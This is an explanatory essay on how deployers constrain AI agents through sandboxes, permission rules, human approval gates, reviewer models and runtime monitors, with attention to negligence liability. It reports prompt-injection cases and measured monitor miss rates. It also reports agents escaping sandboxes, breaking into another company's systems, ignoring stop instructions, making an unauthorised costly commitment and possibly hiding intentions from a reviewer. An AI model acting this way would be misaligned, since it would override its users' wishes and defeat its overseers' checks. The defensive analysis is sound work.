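Sandboxes differ in strength, and *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts them by where the boundary lies. Containers and similar tools share the host computer's kernel. Other sandboxes confine a program within the software that runs its programming language. A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, so an agent that compromised that kernel would still have to get past the software running the virtual machine to reach the host. Anthropic matches the strength of the sandbox to the product's users. Claude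 Code has a lighter sandbox because its users are mostly programmers who can judge a command. Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs in a full virtual machine.

Isolating the agent more strongly in a virtual machine had a drawback that Anthropic had not expected. Its customers' security software could no longer monitor the agent's activity inside the machine, and administrators had to rely on logs retrieved afterwards. A deployer may therefore have to give up some live monitoring to get better isolation.

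Prasakis also distinguishes the boundary that protects the computer from the one between the agent and the outside world, which prevents data leaks and protects outsiders. This matters in a negligence case because the injured person is often an outsider. A deployer who runs an agent in a secure virtual machine with open internet access protects its own computer but does little to protect anyone else.

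### Permission limits

A sandbox gives only coarse control over an agent that has to use systems outside it. If a hospital's agent needs to reach the records database, for example, a network rule can only allow or block the connection. Permission limits apply to each request the agent sends over that connection.

The simplest permission limit removes tools, as when a hospital gives its agent read-only access. If the agent must edit, the hospital can restrict which fields it may change, allowing edits to contact details but not doses, for example, or how much it may change a value. An agent that may pay out up to $100 at a time can do so a thousand times, so a cap on each payment does little to limit the worst-case loss without a cap on the total.

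Credentials need limits too, because a password often gives access to far more than one task requires. In the web version of Claude Code, the real password for the user's code repository never enters the sandbox, so an attacker who took over the agent could not steal it from there. The agent gets a substitute that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending its changes to the branch (the working copy of the code) that the user chose, then attaches the real password and forwards the request.

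Academic systems apply such rules to each tool call, the request an agent makes to a tool, including its details. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email.

1. The opening rules allow one thing, a search for that email.
2. The list turns out to require a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. A language model proposes wider rules, which take effect only after approval.
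3. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the software narrows the rules so that the agent can send Slack messages only to that account.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt and tells the agent why. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

The software treats wider and narrower rules differently. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, and A(P′) the set under the proposed rules, a logic solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), that is, whether the old rules already allowed everything that the new ones would. If so, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Between one approval and the next, the agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

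A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It does not depend on the language model's judgement, so a hostile email that fools the model still cannot widen the rules unnoticed. But rules that were too generous at the start can stay that way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on this ground, noting that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand. It also warns that hostile text could lead the updating step to relax the rules. Whether that happens depends on who approves the wider rules and how carefully they do so.

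### Least privilege and complete mediation

The ideas behind these controls are about fifty years old and come from computers that many people used at once. In 1974 Jerome Saltzer published five security principles based on one such system, Multics (Cryptosmith, *Security Design Principles*, 2012). Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

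Least privilege means that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it also suits agents that nobody is attacking. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation clerks can cancel bookings for passengers they can name but cannot print a list of everyone on a flight.

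Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. The checks must also work during start-up, recovery and shutdown, and designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses an earlier permission. A hospital does not meet this standard if it blocks its agent from editing records through the usual program but forgets to block edits through the overnight import tool.

A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is to list what a program may do instead of what it may not. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something harmless and somebody soon complains, whereas people may never notice a mistake in a list of prohibitions, which allows something that should have been blocked. The argument is stronger for agents, because no one can list everything an agent might try.

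Later writers identified a related danger, the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. An agent fooled by prompt injection is one example. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) recommends hiding each high-risk tool from the agent until the current step needs it and someone has authorised its use.

These principles are old, so a deployer would find it hard to argue in court that nobody had thought of restricting an unpredictable program. But their age would not show that a particular restriction was worth the burden it imposed.

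### Why removing actions limits the worst case

An agent that runs the heating in a block of 100 apartments might adjust each apartment twice a day to save fuel, making 73,000 changes a year. Even if it gets 99.99% of them right, it will make about seven mistakes a year, and nobody can predict which apartments they will affect. Without limits on what it can do, it could turn the heating down so far in a hard frost that pipes freeze and burst, causing $500,000 of damage to tenants' property.

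The owner then installs a separate controller between the agent and the heating to keep every room between 16 and 23 °C. If the agent tries to set a room to 4 °C, the room stays at 16 °C. The agent can now cause at most about $10,000 of damage by changing temperatures, perhaps from mould on furniture and clothes if it keeps the apartments at 16 °C through a damp winter. The owner now knows how much harm a bad change can do, despite being no better at predicting the agent's next change.

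The reasoning works for any agent. Let A be the set of actions available to it, and let W(A) be the greatest harm that any sequence of those actions could cause. Remove some actions, and call the smaller set B. Every sequence that the agent can carry out with B was already available with A, so the worst sequence in B cannot be worse than the worst one in A:

If B ⊆ A, then W(B) ≤ W(A).

This argument does not depend on how the agent chooses, so Matthias's objection about unpredictability does not defeat it. To estimate W(B), the owner needs to understand pipes, damp and insurance claims, which people already know a lot about.

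The inequality covers the worst-case loss, not the average loss. Suppose the agent can also close the building's main water valve. If the owner removes that power, the agent can no longer cut off everybody's water by mistake, but it also can't stop a leak. If leaks are common, the average loss may rise even though the worst possible loss has not. A deployer who wants to reduce harm has to consider which actions a limit removes, not just how many.

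The comparison also assumes that nothing else changes, but limits tend to change what people do. Anthropic points out that a tight boundary lets a company relax its oversight of individual actions. That may be a sensible trade. But if the owner of the apartments installs the controller and then dismisses the night caretaker, who used to notice cold radiators, the building may be more dangerous than estimated.

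### Three conditions

A limit on what an agent can do holds only if every action passes through a check, the agent cannot alter that check, and the permitted actions have limited effects. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two hold.

Complete mediation, again, requires that every action be checked. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists ways this can fail: the agent reaches a command line outside the sandbox, uses a helper tool that runs outside it, or communicates through a channel that nobody filters. A check can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that some code in a project could run before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust that project. The company fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

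In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker and used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that it allows a tool call only if the call satisfies the written rules. They state that the proof assumes every consequential call goes through the checker, the rules are right, and the checker gets accurate information about the world. The last assumption would matter in the apartments, because if a room's thermometer hangs above a radiator, the controller will record 16 °C while the pipes on the far wall freeze.

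The agent must not be able to alter the check. In the heating example, an agent with the controller's password could widen the range. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early hardware safeguard, a register that held the limits of the memory each program could use and that only a supervising program could change. Jing did something similar in software by keeping the rules and logs where the agent could not write to them.

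More capable agents make this condition harder to meet. Anthropic reports that its models have, without being asked, escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and in 2026 an OpenAI agent system broke out of its sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Using established isolation tools helps. In Anthropic's products, the widely used tools held up, and the failures were in components the company had written itself. A deployer that builds its own sandbox when a well-tested one is available may have to justify that choice.

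Deployers are most likely to overlook the third condition, that permitted actions have limited effects, because harm can occur even when the control works perfectly. Suppose the heating agent can also send email. It concludes that the boiler needs an inspection and writes to a contractor, who comes during a frost and turns the boiler off. The controller is still set to 16 °C, but without heat the pipes freeze, again causing $500,000 in damage.

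Every temperature the agent requested was within the allowed range. The owner had worked out the $10,000 worst case from the temperature settings alone, but the agent could also send email, so $10,000 was never a limit on the damage it could do to the building. Removing the agent's email would make that limit hold. If the agent needs email to report faults, the owner could have a person approve any message that asks for work on the boiler. Letting the agent write only to the caretaker would help less, because the caretaker could also turn off the boiler.

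The sandbox for Anthropic's Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account through that approved connection. Anthropic concluded that approving an address is a "capability grant", since it gives the agent every function available there. Its software now also checks which account a request belongs to.

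Permission limits cannot block harmful choices that look exactly like permitted ones. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop an outsider from persuading a shopping agent to prefer the outsider's product to equally valid alternatives, because buying a product is the agent's job. A spending cap limits the loss but does not ensure that the agent chooses well.

### What tests of these limits found

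Researchers have measured how much harm such limits prevent and how much they reduce useful work. Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo and ASB, two sets of simulated tasks that include prompt-injection attacks. Sankar and colleagues tested five small Qwen models, made by Alibaba, on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, with 45 rules to follow. In a separate test with attackers, covering seven fields including medicine and finance, they gave the agents read-only access. Jing compared rule checks alone with the same checks backed by an operating-system sandbox.

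| Test | Limit added | Harm without and with the limit | Useful work without and with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Rules on each tool call | 39.9% of attacks succeeded, then 1.0% | About the same |
| Shi and colleagues, ASB | Rules on each tool call | 70.3% of attacks succeeded, then 3.9% | About the same |
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | Rules written for the job, with reasons given for refusals | At least 33 forbidden calls carried out, then none | 72.7% of tasks completed, then 70.9% |
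| Sankar and colleagues, attacks | Read-only access | 57.9% of direct attacks succeeded, then 5.9% | 53.1% of tasks completed, then 12.5% |
| Jing | A sandbox behind existing rules | 30.8% of attacks succeeded, then 7.7% | No harmless tasks refused, then 11.1% |

The attack figures are useful mainly as evidence of how much a limit changes the outcome once something has gone wrong. They are not accident rates, because most tasks in ordinary use involve no attacker. The customer-service figures come closer to ordinary conditions, and forbidden calls were rare there, occurring in 28 of 1,390 unrestricted runs (2%).

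Read-only access reduced the agents' usefulness by far the most, because many tasks required them to change something. In medicine, for example, agents could not register patients. The telephone company's tasks rarely involved changes, so agents completed about 75% of them with or without the restriction, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the other settings, attacks succeeded less often partly because the agents could hardly do anything, harmful or useful. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the test overstates the protection that a more practical set of permissions would give.

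Rules written for the job did much better, with completion falling only from 72.7% to 70.9%, a drop small enough to be chance. When the software refused a call without giving a reason, completion fell to 68.9%, which is unlikely to be chance. This suggests that limits lower completion partly because the agent doesn't know what it did wrong, and that a deployer can reduce this loss by giving reasons for refusals, without weakening the limit.

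Shi and colleagues' results need a different qualification, because in their main tests the software accepted every proposed widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore does not measure the mathematical guarantee, which gives little protection if approval is automatic. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The main tests also used GPT-4o, which is far behind today's best models. A stronger agent cannot get past a fixed rule by persuasion, but it may be better at finding routes that the rule's author forgot to block.

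Jing worked alone on a single computer and partly simulated the sandbox, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the comparison. In a second experiment with the real software, 45 of 88 harmful commands ran only when the sandbox was off, and none ran only when it was on. In one case, the sandbox still let the agent delete a file outside the permitted area without warning. It also blocked six of 54 harmless tasks because two lists of permitted folders did not match. Better configuration might have avoided most of these refusals.

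Other systems have also lost little useful work in tests. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, just before a tool call runs, where the information behind it came from and whether the user's request authorises its effects. Across eight sets of security tests, the system had the lowest attack success rate, with no ties, in 62 of 79 comparisons and lost at most three percentage points of useful work. Checks can also increase the amount of work done. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short programs that block a forbidden change to a database before it happens. Without them, the change could go unnoticed and make the rest of the task impossible to complete correctly.

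Companies mostly measure the effect of sandboxing by how often agents interrupt their work. In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither figure measures harm to people, and both companies were promoting a product, but the results weaken the argument that sandboxes only hinder work.

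Setting up a sandbox still takes effort. Cursor warns that ordinary steps in building and testing software often need unexpected privileges, which a crude sandbox would block. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, and their complaints included difficult installation and awkward file sharing. The sample was small and recruited largely through Prasakis's own contacts, so the figure is a weak guide to what most users do.

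None of these systems can do much to prevent harm from what an agent writes. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that worked through the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the checker on, compared with 41.0% without it. In medicine, five kinds of direct attack, including attempts to falsify a diagnosis or make the agent ignore an allergy, still succeeded between 21% and 37% of the time. Even with read-only access, the hospital's agent could wrongly tell a doctor that a patient has no allergies.

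## Choosing which actions need human approval

The agent that heats the 100 apartments has two powers that are dangerous but hard to do without. It can shut off the boiler so an engineer can service it, and it can close the main water valve to stop a leak. An approval gate lets the owner leave the agent both powers but require a person to approve each use first.

When an action needs human approval, software outside the model has to make the agent wait for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

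No one has time to approve every action an agent takes. Reviewing all 73,000 of the agent's yearly temperature changes at two minutes each would take about 2,430 hours, which is more than a full-time job. Suppose the agent also tries to shut off the boiler or the water 104 times a year, either directly or by asking a contractor. Reviewing only those attempts would take about three and a half hours a year. The owner can leave the temperature changes unreviewed with little risk, because the controller already limits the damage they can do.

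### Sorting the actions

The owner could sort the agent's actions like this:

1. List what the agent can do, including what it can get other people to do. An email that brings a contractor to turn off the boiler belongs on the list.
2. For each action, work out whether someone could undo it before it did any harm.
3. Identify who would suffer if it went wrong, and whether they agreed to the risk. The tenants did not choose the agent.
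4. Estimate the largest plausible loss, both from a single action and from the same action repeated many times.
5. Block actions that the agent never needs, allow those that are easy to undo and can do little damage, and hold everything else for a person.
6. Multiply the number of held actions by the time a proper check takes. If the total is more than anyone can spare, give the agent fewer powers or make more of its actions reversible.
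7. Decide what happens when nobody answers.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and sending any remaining actions to a person for approval. An action that nobody thought to classify therefore waits for approval instead of running.

| Action | Can someone undo it in time? | Who bears the loss? | Largest likely loss | Decision |
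|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a room between 16 and 23 °C | Usually | One household at a time | $10,000 | Allow |
| Shut off the boiler, or ask a contractor to work on it | Not once the pipes have frozen | Every household | $500,000 | Ask |
| Close the main water valve | Yes, by reopening it | Every household | Some hours without water | Ask, but close it if a sensor detects a leak and nobody answers within five minutes |
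| Change the controller's temperature range | Perhaps not before a frost | Every household | $500,000 | Block |

Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances, including whether there is a backup. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. If a deployer makes a copy before every deletion, the agent can delete files without asking, and the approver can focus on actions that no backup can reverse.

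Reading is not always safe, because disclosure can't be undone. An agent that reads a bank statement changes nothing at the bank, but its operator may then have seen private information. Yan sorts actions into spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The programmers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed drew a similar distinction. Of these programmers, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

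Some actions are hard for software to classify. Deciding whether an email "asks for work on the boiler" takes judgement, since a message that only mentions a strange noise may also prompt a visit from the contractor. Holding every message to the boiler contractor for approval is cruder, but a simple program can enforce it.

### What the approver must see

Someone who sees only a command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, a settings file makes it delete the source code and its history.

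*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in a sandbox with the network switched off, then sends a reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the earlier state. In their tests, the reviewer was a language model. On 682 tasks designed to tempt an agent into causing harm, 6.7% ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. On 102 tasks where the danger was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under the existing systems.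 The system wrongly blocked only 1% of matching tasks with a harmless tool, so it did not get these results by refusing everything.

Nobody can rehearse a boiler shut-off in this way, but the owner can predict its effects well enough. The agent's request should include how long the boiler will be off, the forecast outdoor temperature, how long the pipes can go without heat and the reason for the shut-off. Without the forecast, the caretaker can't properly judge the risk of frozen pipes, so their approval provides very little protection.

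Relying on approvers to look for the missing fact themselves is risky. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw work done by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

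The action that runs must also be the one the person approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each approval with the reviewer's identity, the evidence they saw, the exact item they approved and the version of the rules in force. A separate program holds the password for the action and does not run it if any of these does not match. The agent could not then reuse the caretaker's approval of a two-hour shut-off on a mild morning for one on a freezing night.

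Such a record is also better evidence than the usual log. An entry that reads "Alice approved" does not show what Alice approved or what she knew at the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed such records from 271,035 past items of code review, translation and writing assistance. This is good evidence that deployers could keep them, but the study did not test whether people who use the system make better decisions.

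Some systems let the approver change an action instead of only accepting or refusing it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action over to a person, who may alter its details or add information before it runs. A caretaker with that option could cut a six-hour shut-off to two hours.

### How well people review

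Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that experienced users also interrupt their agents more often, which may mean that some of them now watch the agent work instead of approving each action.

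A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse is a better measure. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

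The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support a product that replaces the prompts. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Someone who reviewed every temperature change in the apartments would get 200 requests a day. The agent makes about seven mistakes a year, so a reviewer who noticed 5% of them would catch one about every three years, after more than 6,000 hours of checking.

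Of the 107 programmers who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that people will concentrate on risky requests if they can identify them.

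People without a software background did better in Yan's experiment than Anthropic's testers did. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually allowed 40% of those seven. That figure includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed and few people would mind. Without the call, the figure falls to 32%, but a third of these participants still let the agent read private messages. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

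Yan had another group write rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked them about. Overall, the share of unrequested actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for the people who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), yet they felt just as much in control.

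The experiment put no real money or private data at stake, and it doesn't show why the people who wrote rules approved more. But it suggests that "ask" is a less cautious choice than it looks, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes. If the owner of the apartments would never accept some action, blocking it is safer than planning to refuse it when asked.

None of these studies tested anyone with as light a load as a caretaker who gets two requests a week. If the requests are clear, the caretaker's error rate is probably lower than the rates in these studies.

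### Models that review in a person's place

Developers have responded to approval fatigue by having a second language model approve or refuse the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version. Simple rules let through harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A quick check screens everything else, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. The reviewer model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so these cannot influence its decision. A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason, and after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

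Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the starting mode on every plan.

OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex, reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer model examined the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* page, switching to auto-review replaces the reviewer but leaves the sandbox and its limits the same.

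| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command each, 1,053 in total | 86% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% | Anthropic |
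| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 17% comes from the most realistic of these tests, which covered only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

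Auto mode therefore seems weakest when instructions are vague. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. An owner who tells the heating agent to "get the boiler ready for winter" creates the same problem, because it is unclear whether the instruction covers shutting the boiler off.

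Auto-review approves about 99% of requests, slightly more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve, yet it caught 90% of the test cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. A plaintiff will therefore need better evidence than a high approval rate to prove that a reviewer was careless.

A reviewer model's approval is not human approval, since no person knew about the action before it ran. Someone only decided earlier to switch the reviewer on and to accept or change its rules. This matters if a statute or contract requires human involvement. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, so a deployer relying on a reviewer model would have to argue that supervising the model is enough.

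Negligence law is more flexible, because it requires reasonable care, and a court could well decide that relying on a good reviewer model was more careful than relying on a tired employee. But a model that outperforms tired employees may not be better than a caretaker with two clear requests a week. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that simulated attacks sometimes misled their reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that an agent hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless. For the boiler, the owner can use both kinds of review and could let the model reject bad requests before the caretaker sees them.

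### Oversight without the capacity for it

Lawmakers often require human oversight without checking whether anyone can provide it, Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the online Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Htin cites the AI Act and a California bill that would require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. In both cases, lawmakers assume that the person in charge has the attention and technical understanding to catch an error.

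Htin gives two reasons for doubt. People trust automated systems too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2016 experiment, participants in a simulated fire followed a robot they had already seen malfunction instead of leaving by a clearly marked safe route. People also lose concentration when they watch a system that nearly always works. Before the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021, the pilots did not notice from their instruments for several minutes that the automatic throttle had gone wrong.

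When such a system fails, the human supervisor may become what Htin calls a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for faults in the design. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

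These pilots and drivers had to notice problems on their own during long periods when nothing happened. An approval gate is easier for people because the software stops and alerts them when there is a decision to make. Htin's criticism therefore applies fully to 200 requests a day but much less to two a week. It also applies to rare requests if the approver cannot understand them, just as a caretaker who knows nothing about pipes cannot guard against a bad shut-off.

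Htin would make deployers liable for putting a person in charge without designing the work around human abilities. One suggested remedy is deliberate friction, such as having a judge write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score, so that the score does not anchor the judgement. The heating system could likewise make the caretaker enter the lowest forecast temperature before the approve button appears. Htin also wants staff to practise with failures, because someone who has only seen good requests may not recognise a bad one.

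### Gates as part of the design

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) puts the duty of care mainly on developers. Its "Reasonable Agent Standard" requires an agent to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Agents must also disclose uncertainty, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

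One of Yao's cases shows what a gate could prevent. In 2026 Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly €4,000. This was an easy case for a gate, since anyone who saw the price would have understood the risk. Yao notes that coding agents already ask before technically risky steps such as running commands, but that their gates may not cover risks of this legal and financial kind. (Heyneman's loss was purely financial, so an ordinary negligence claim might have failed even without a gate.)

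Yao argues that courts can apply the standard without expertise in machine learning, because they can check whether the gates exist. This is an advantage over asking a jury whether a model's output was reasonable. But a gate's existence is weak evidence that it works. Yao admits that users may start confirming out of habit, and a developer could technically meet the standard with an agent that constantly asks for confirmation.

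Courts should therefore also look at how many requests people received, what information the requests contained and how often people caught bad ones. A deployer can measure how often people catch bad requests by planting an occasional dangerous one that does nothing if approved, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the caretaker approves a planted shut-off request in a hard frost, the owner learns without any harm that the approval step is not working. An owner who then changes nothing will find it difficult to rely on that step in court.

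### When approval shifts responsibility

Suppose the caretaker approves shutting off the boiler and the pipes freeze. If the request showed that the boiler would be off for eight hours at −10 °C and that the pipes could freeze after four, the caretaker made a bad decision and can fairly take much of the blame. If it was the 150th request of the day and showed only a line of code, the approval recorded the caretaker's name but gave almost no protection, and the fault lies mostly with whoever designed the approval step.

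Approval is a good reason to hold someone responsible only if they could see what made the action dangerous, had the time and knowledge to judge it, and were free to refuse. Htin describes social workers who face blame for ignoring an algorithm if a tragedy follows, and for obeying it if it turns out to be biased. A caretaker whose employer complains about every delayed shut-off is in a similar position.

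Yao would let a user's decision to turn off approval requirements count against them if it was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. A user who knowingly gave an agent unlimited authority to make payments might bear part of the loss from a bad payment. But Yao would not let a general setting such as "send replies autonomously" excuse an agent's design when the agent invents damaging claims about a stranger, because the stranger never agreed to anything.

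The tenants did not agree to the shut-off either, so the caretaker's approval cannot take away their claims. If the caretaker is the owner's employee, the tenants can usually sue the owner for the caretaker's carelessness as well as for a badly designed approval gate. Approval matters more when it comes from a customer, because the company that supplied the agent may cite it to argue that the company owes less, or nothing. That argument is weak if the company's own data show that customers approve nearly everything and it kept sending them the same prompts.

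## Monitoring the agent while it runs

The heating agent makes 73,000 temperature changes a year without asking, and a caretaker who approves two requests a week sees none of them. The controller keeps every room between 16 and 23 °C, but the agent can still do harm within that range, for example by letting a frail tenant's bedroom drop to 16 °C every night to save fuel. A runtime monitor may catch such mistakes without anyone reading every change.

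Some monitors enforce exact rules, which always give the same result for the same facts. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing such rules. For example, a rule might check each payment before the agent makes it and require the user's confirmation if the amount exceeds a threshold.

Other monitors estimate whether behaviour is harmful, either by comparing it with patterns from earlier runs or by having a language model read the record of the agent's actions, as reviewer models do before an action runs. Someone has to decide how suspicious an action must look to trigger an alarm. Such a monitor might notice the cold bedroom, which breaks no rule, but it will also miss some harmful changes and raise alarms about harmless ones.

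### Rules that a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out what rule-enforcing monitors can achieve. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered a monitor that watches a single run of a program, step by step. It cannot see what the program will do later or might have done in another run, and all it can do is halt the program before the next step. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets these conditions:

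1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
2. If a run breaks the rule, the violation shows after a finite number of steps.
3. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can put it right.

Let P(r) mean that run r keeps the rule. The second and third conditions then become:

If P(r) is false, P is already false for the first i steps of r, for some number i.

If P(r) is false and r is finite, P is false for r followed by any further steps.

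Computer scientists call rules that meet all three conditions safety properties. An example is "Never set a room below 16 °C", because a violation would occur at a definite request and the monitor can halt the agent just before it. "Eventually restore the heating" is not a safety property, because the agent might still restore the heating however long it has been off, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

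Adding a deadline, as in "restore the heating within four hours", does not make the rule enforceable by halting the agent, even though a violation would then show at a definite time. If a monitor halts the heating agent after three hours and 59 minutes, time keeps passing but the agent can no longer turn the boiler back on, so the monitor has made the violation more likely. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource.

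| Rule for the heating agent | When a violation shows | Can halting the agent enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never set a room below 16 °C | At the request | Yes |
| Send no email after opening a tenant's file | At the first email | Yes, if the monitor remembers that the agent opened the file |
| Restore the heating within four hours | When the four hours end | No, because time keeps passing |
| Eventually restore the heating | Never | No |

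The email rule is stricter than it needs to be. The owner wants the agent not to reveal anything about the tenants, but whether a message reveals something can depend on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. That dependence breaks the first condition. Banning all email after the agent opens a file prevents such leaks by email, but it also blocks harmless messages.

Researchers later modelled monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert their own, and proved that these can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) also refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For the heating, the practical answer is to give the monitor its own connection to the boiler, so that it can restore the heat after three and a half hours whatever the agent does. Some monitors for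 coding agents now intervene more gently. The one in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) checks each step before it runs and, if the agent is drifting off course, gets advice on how to steer it back.

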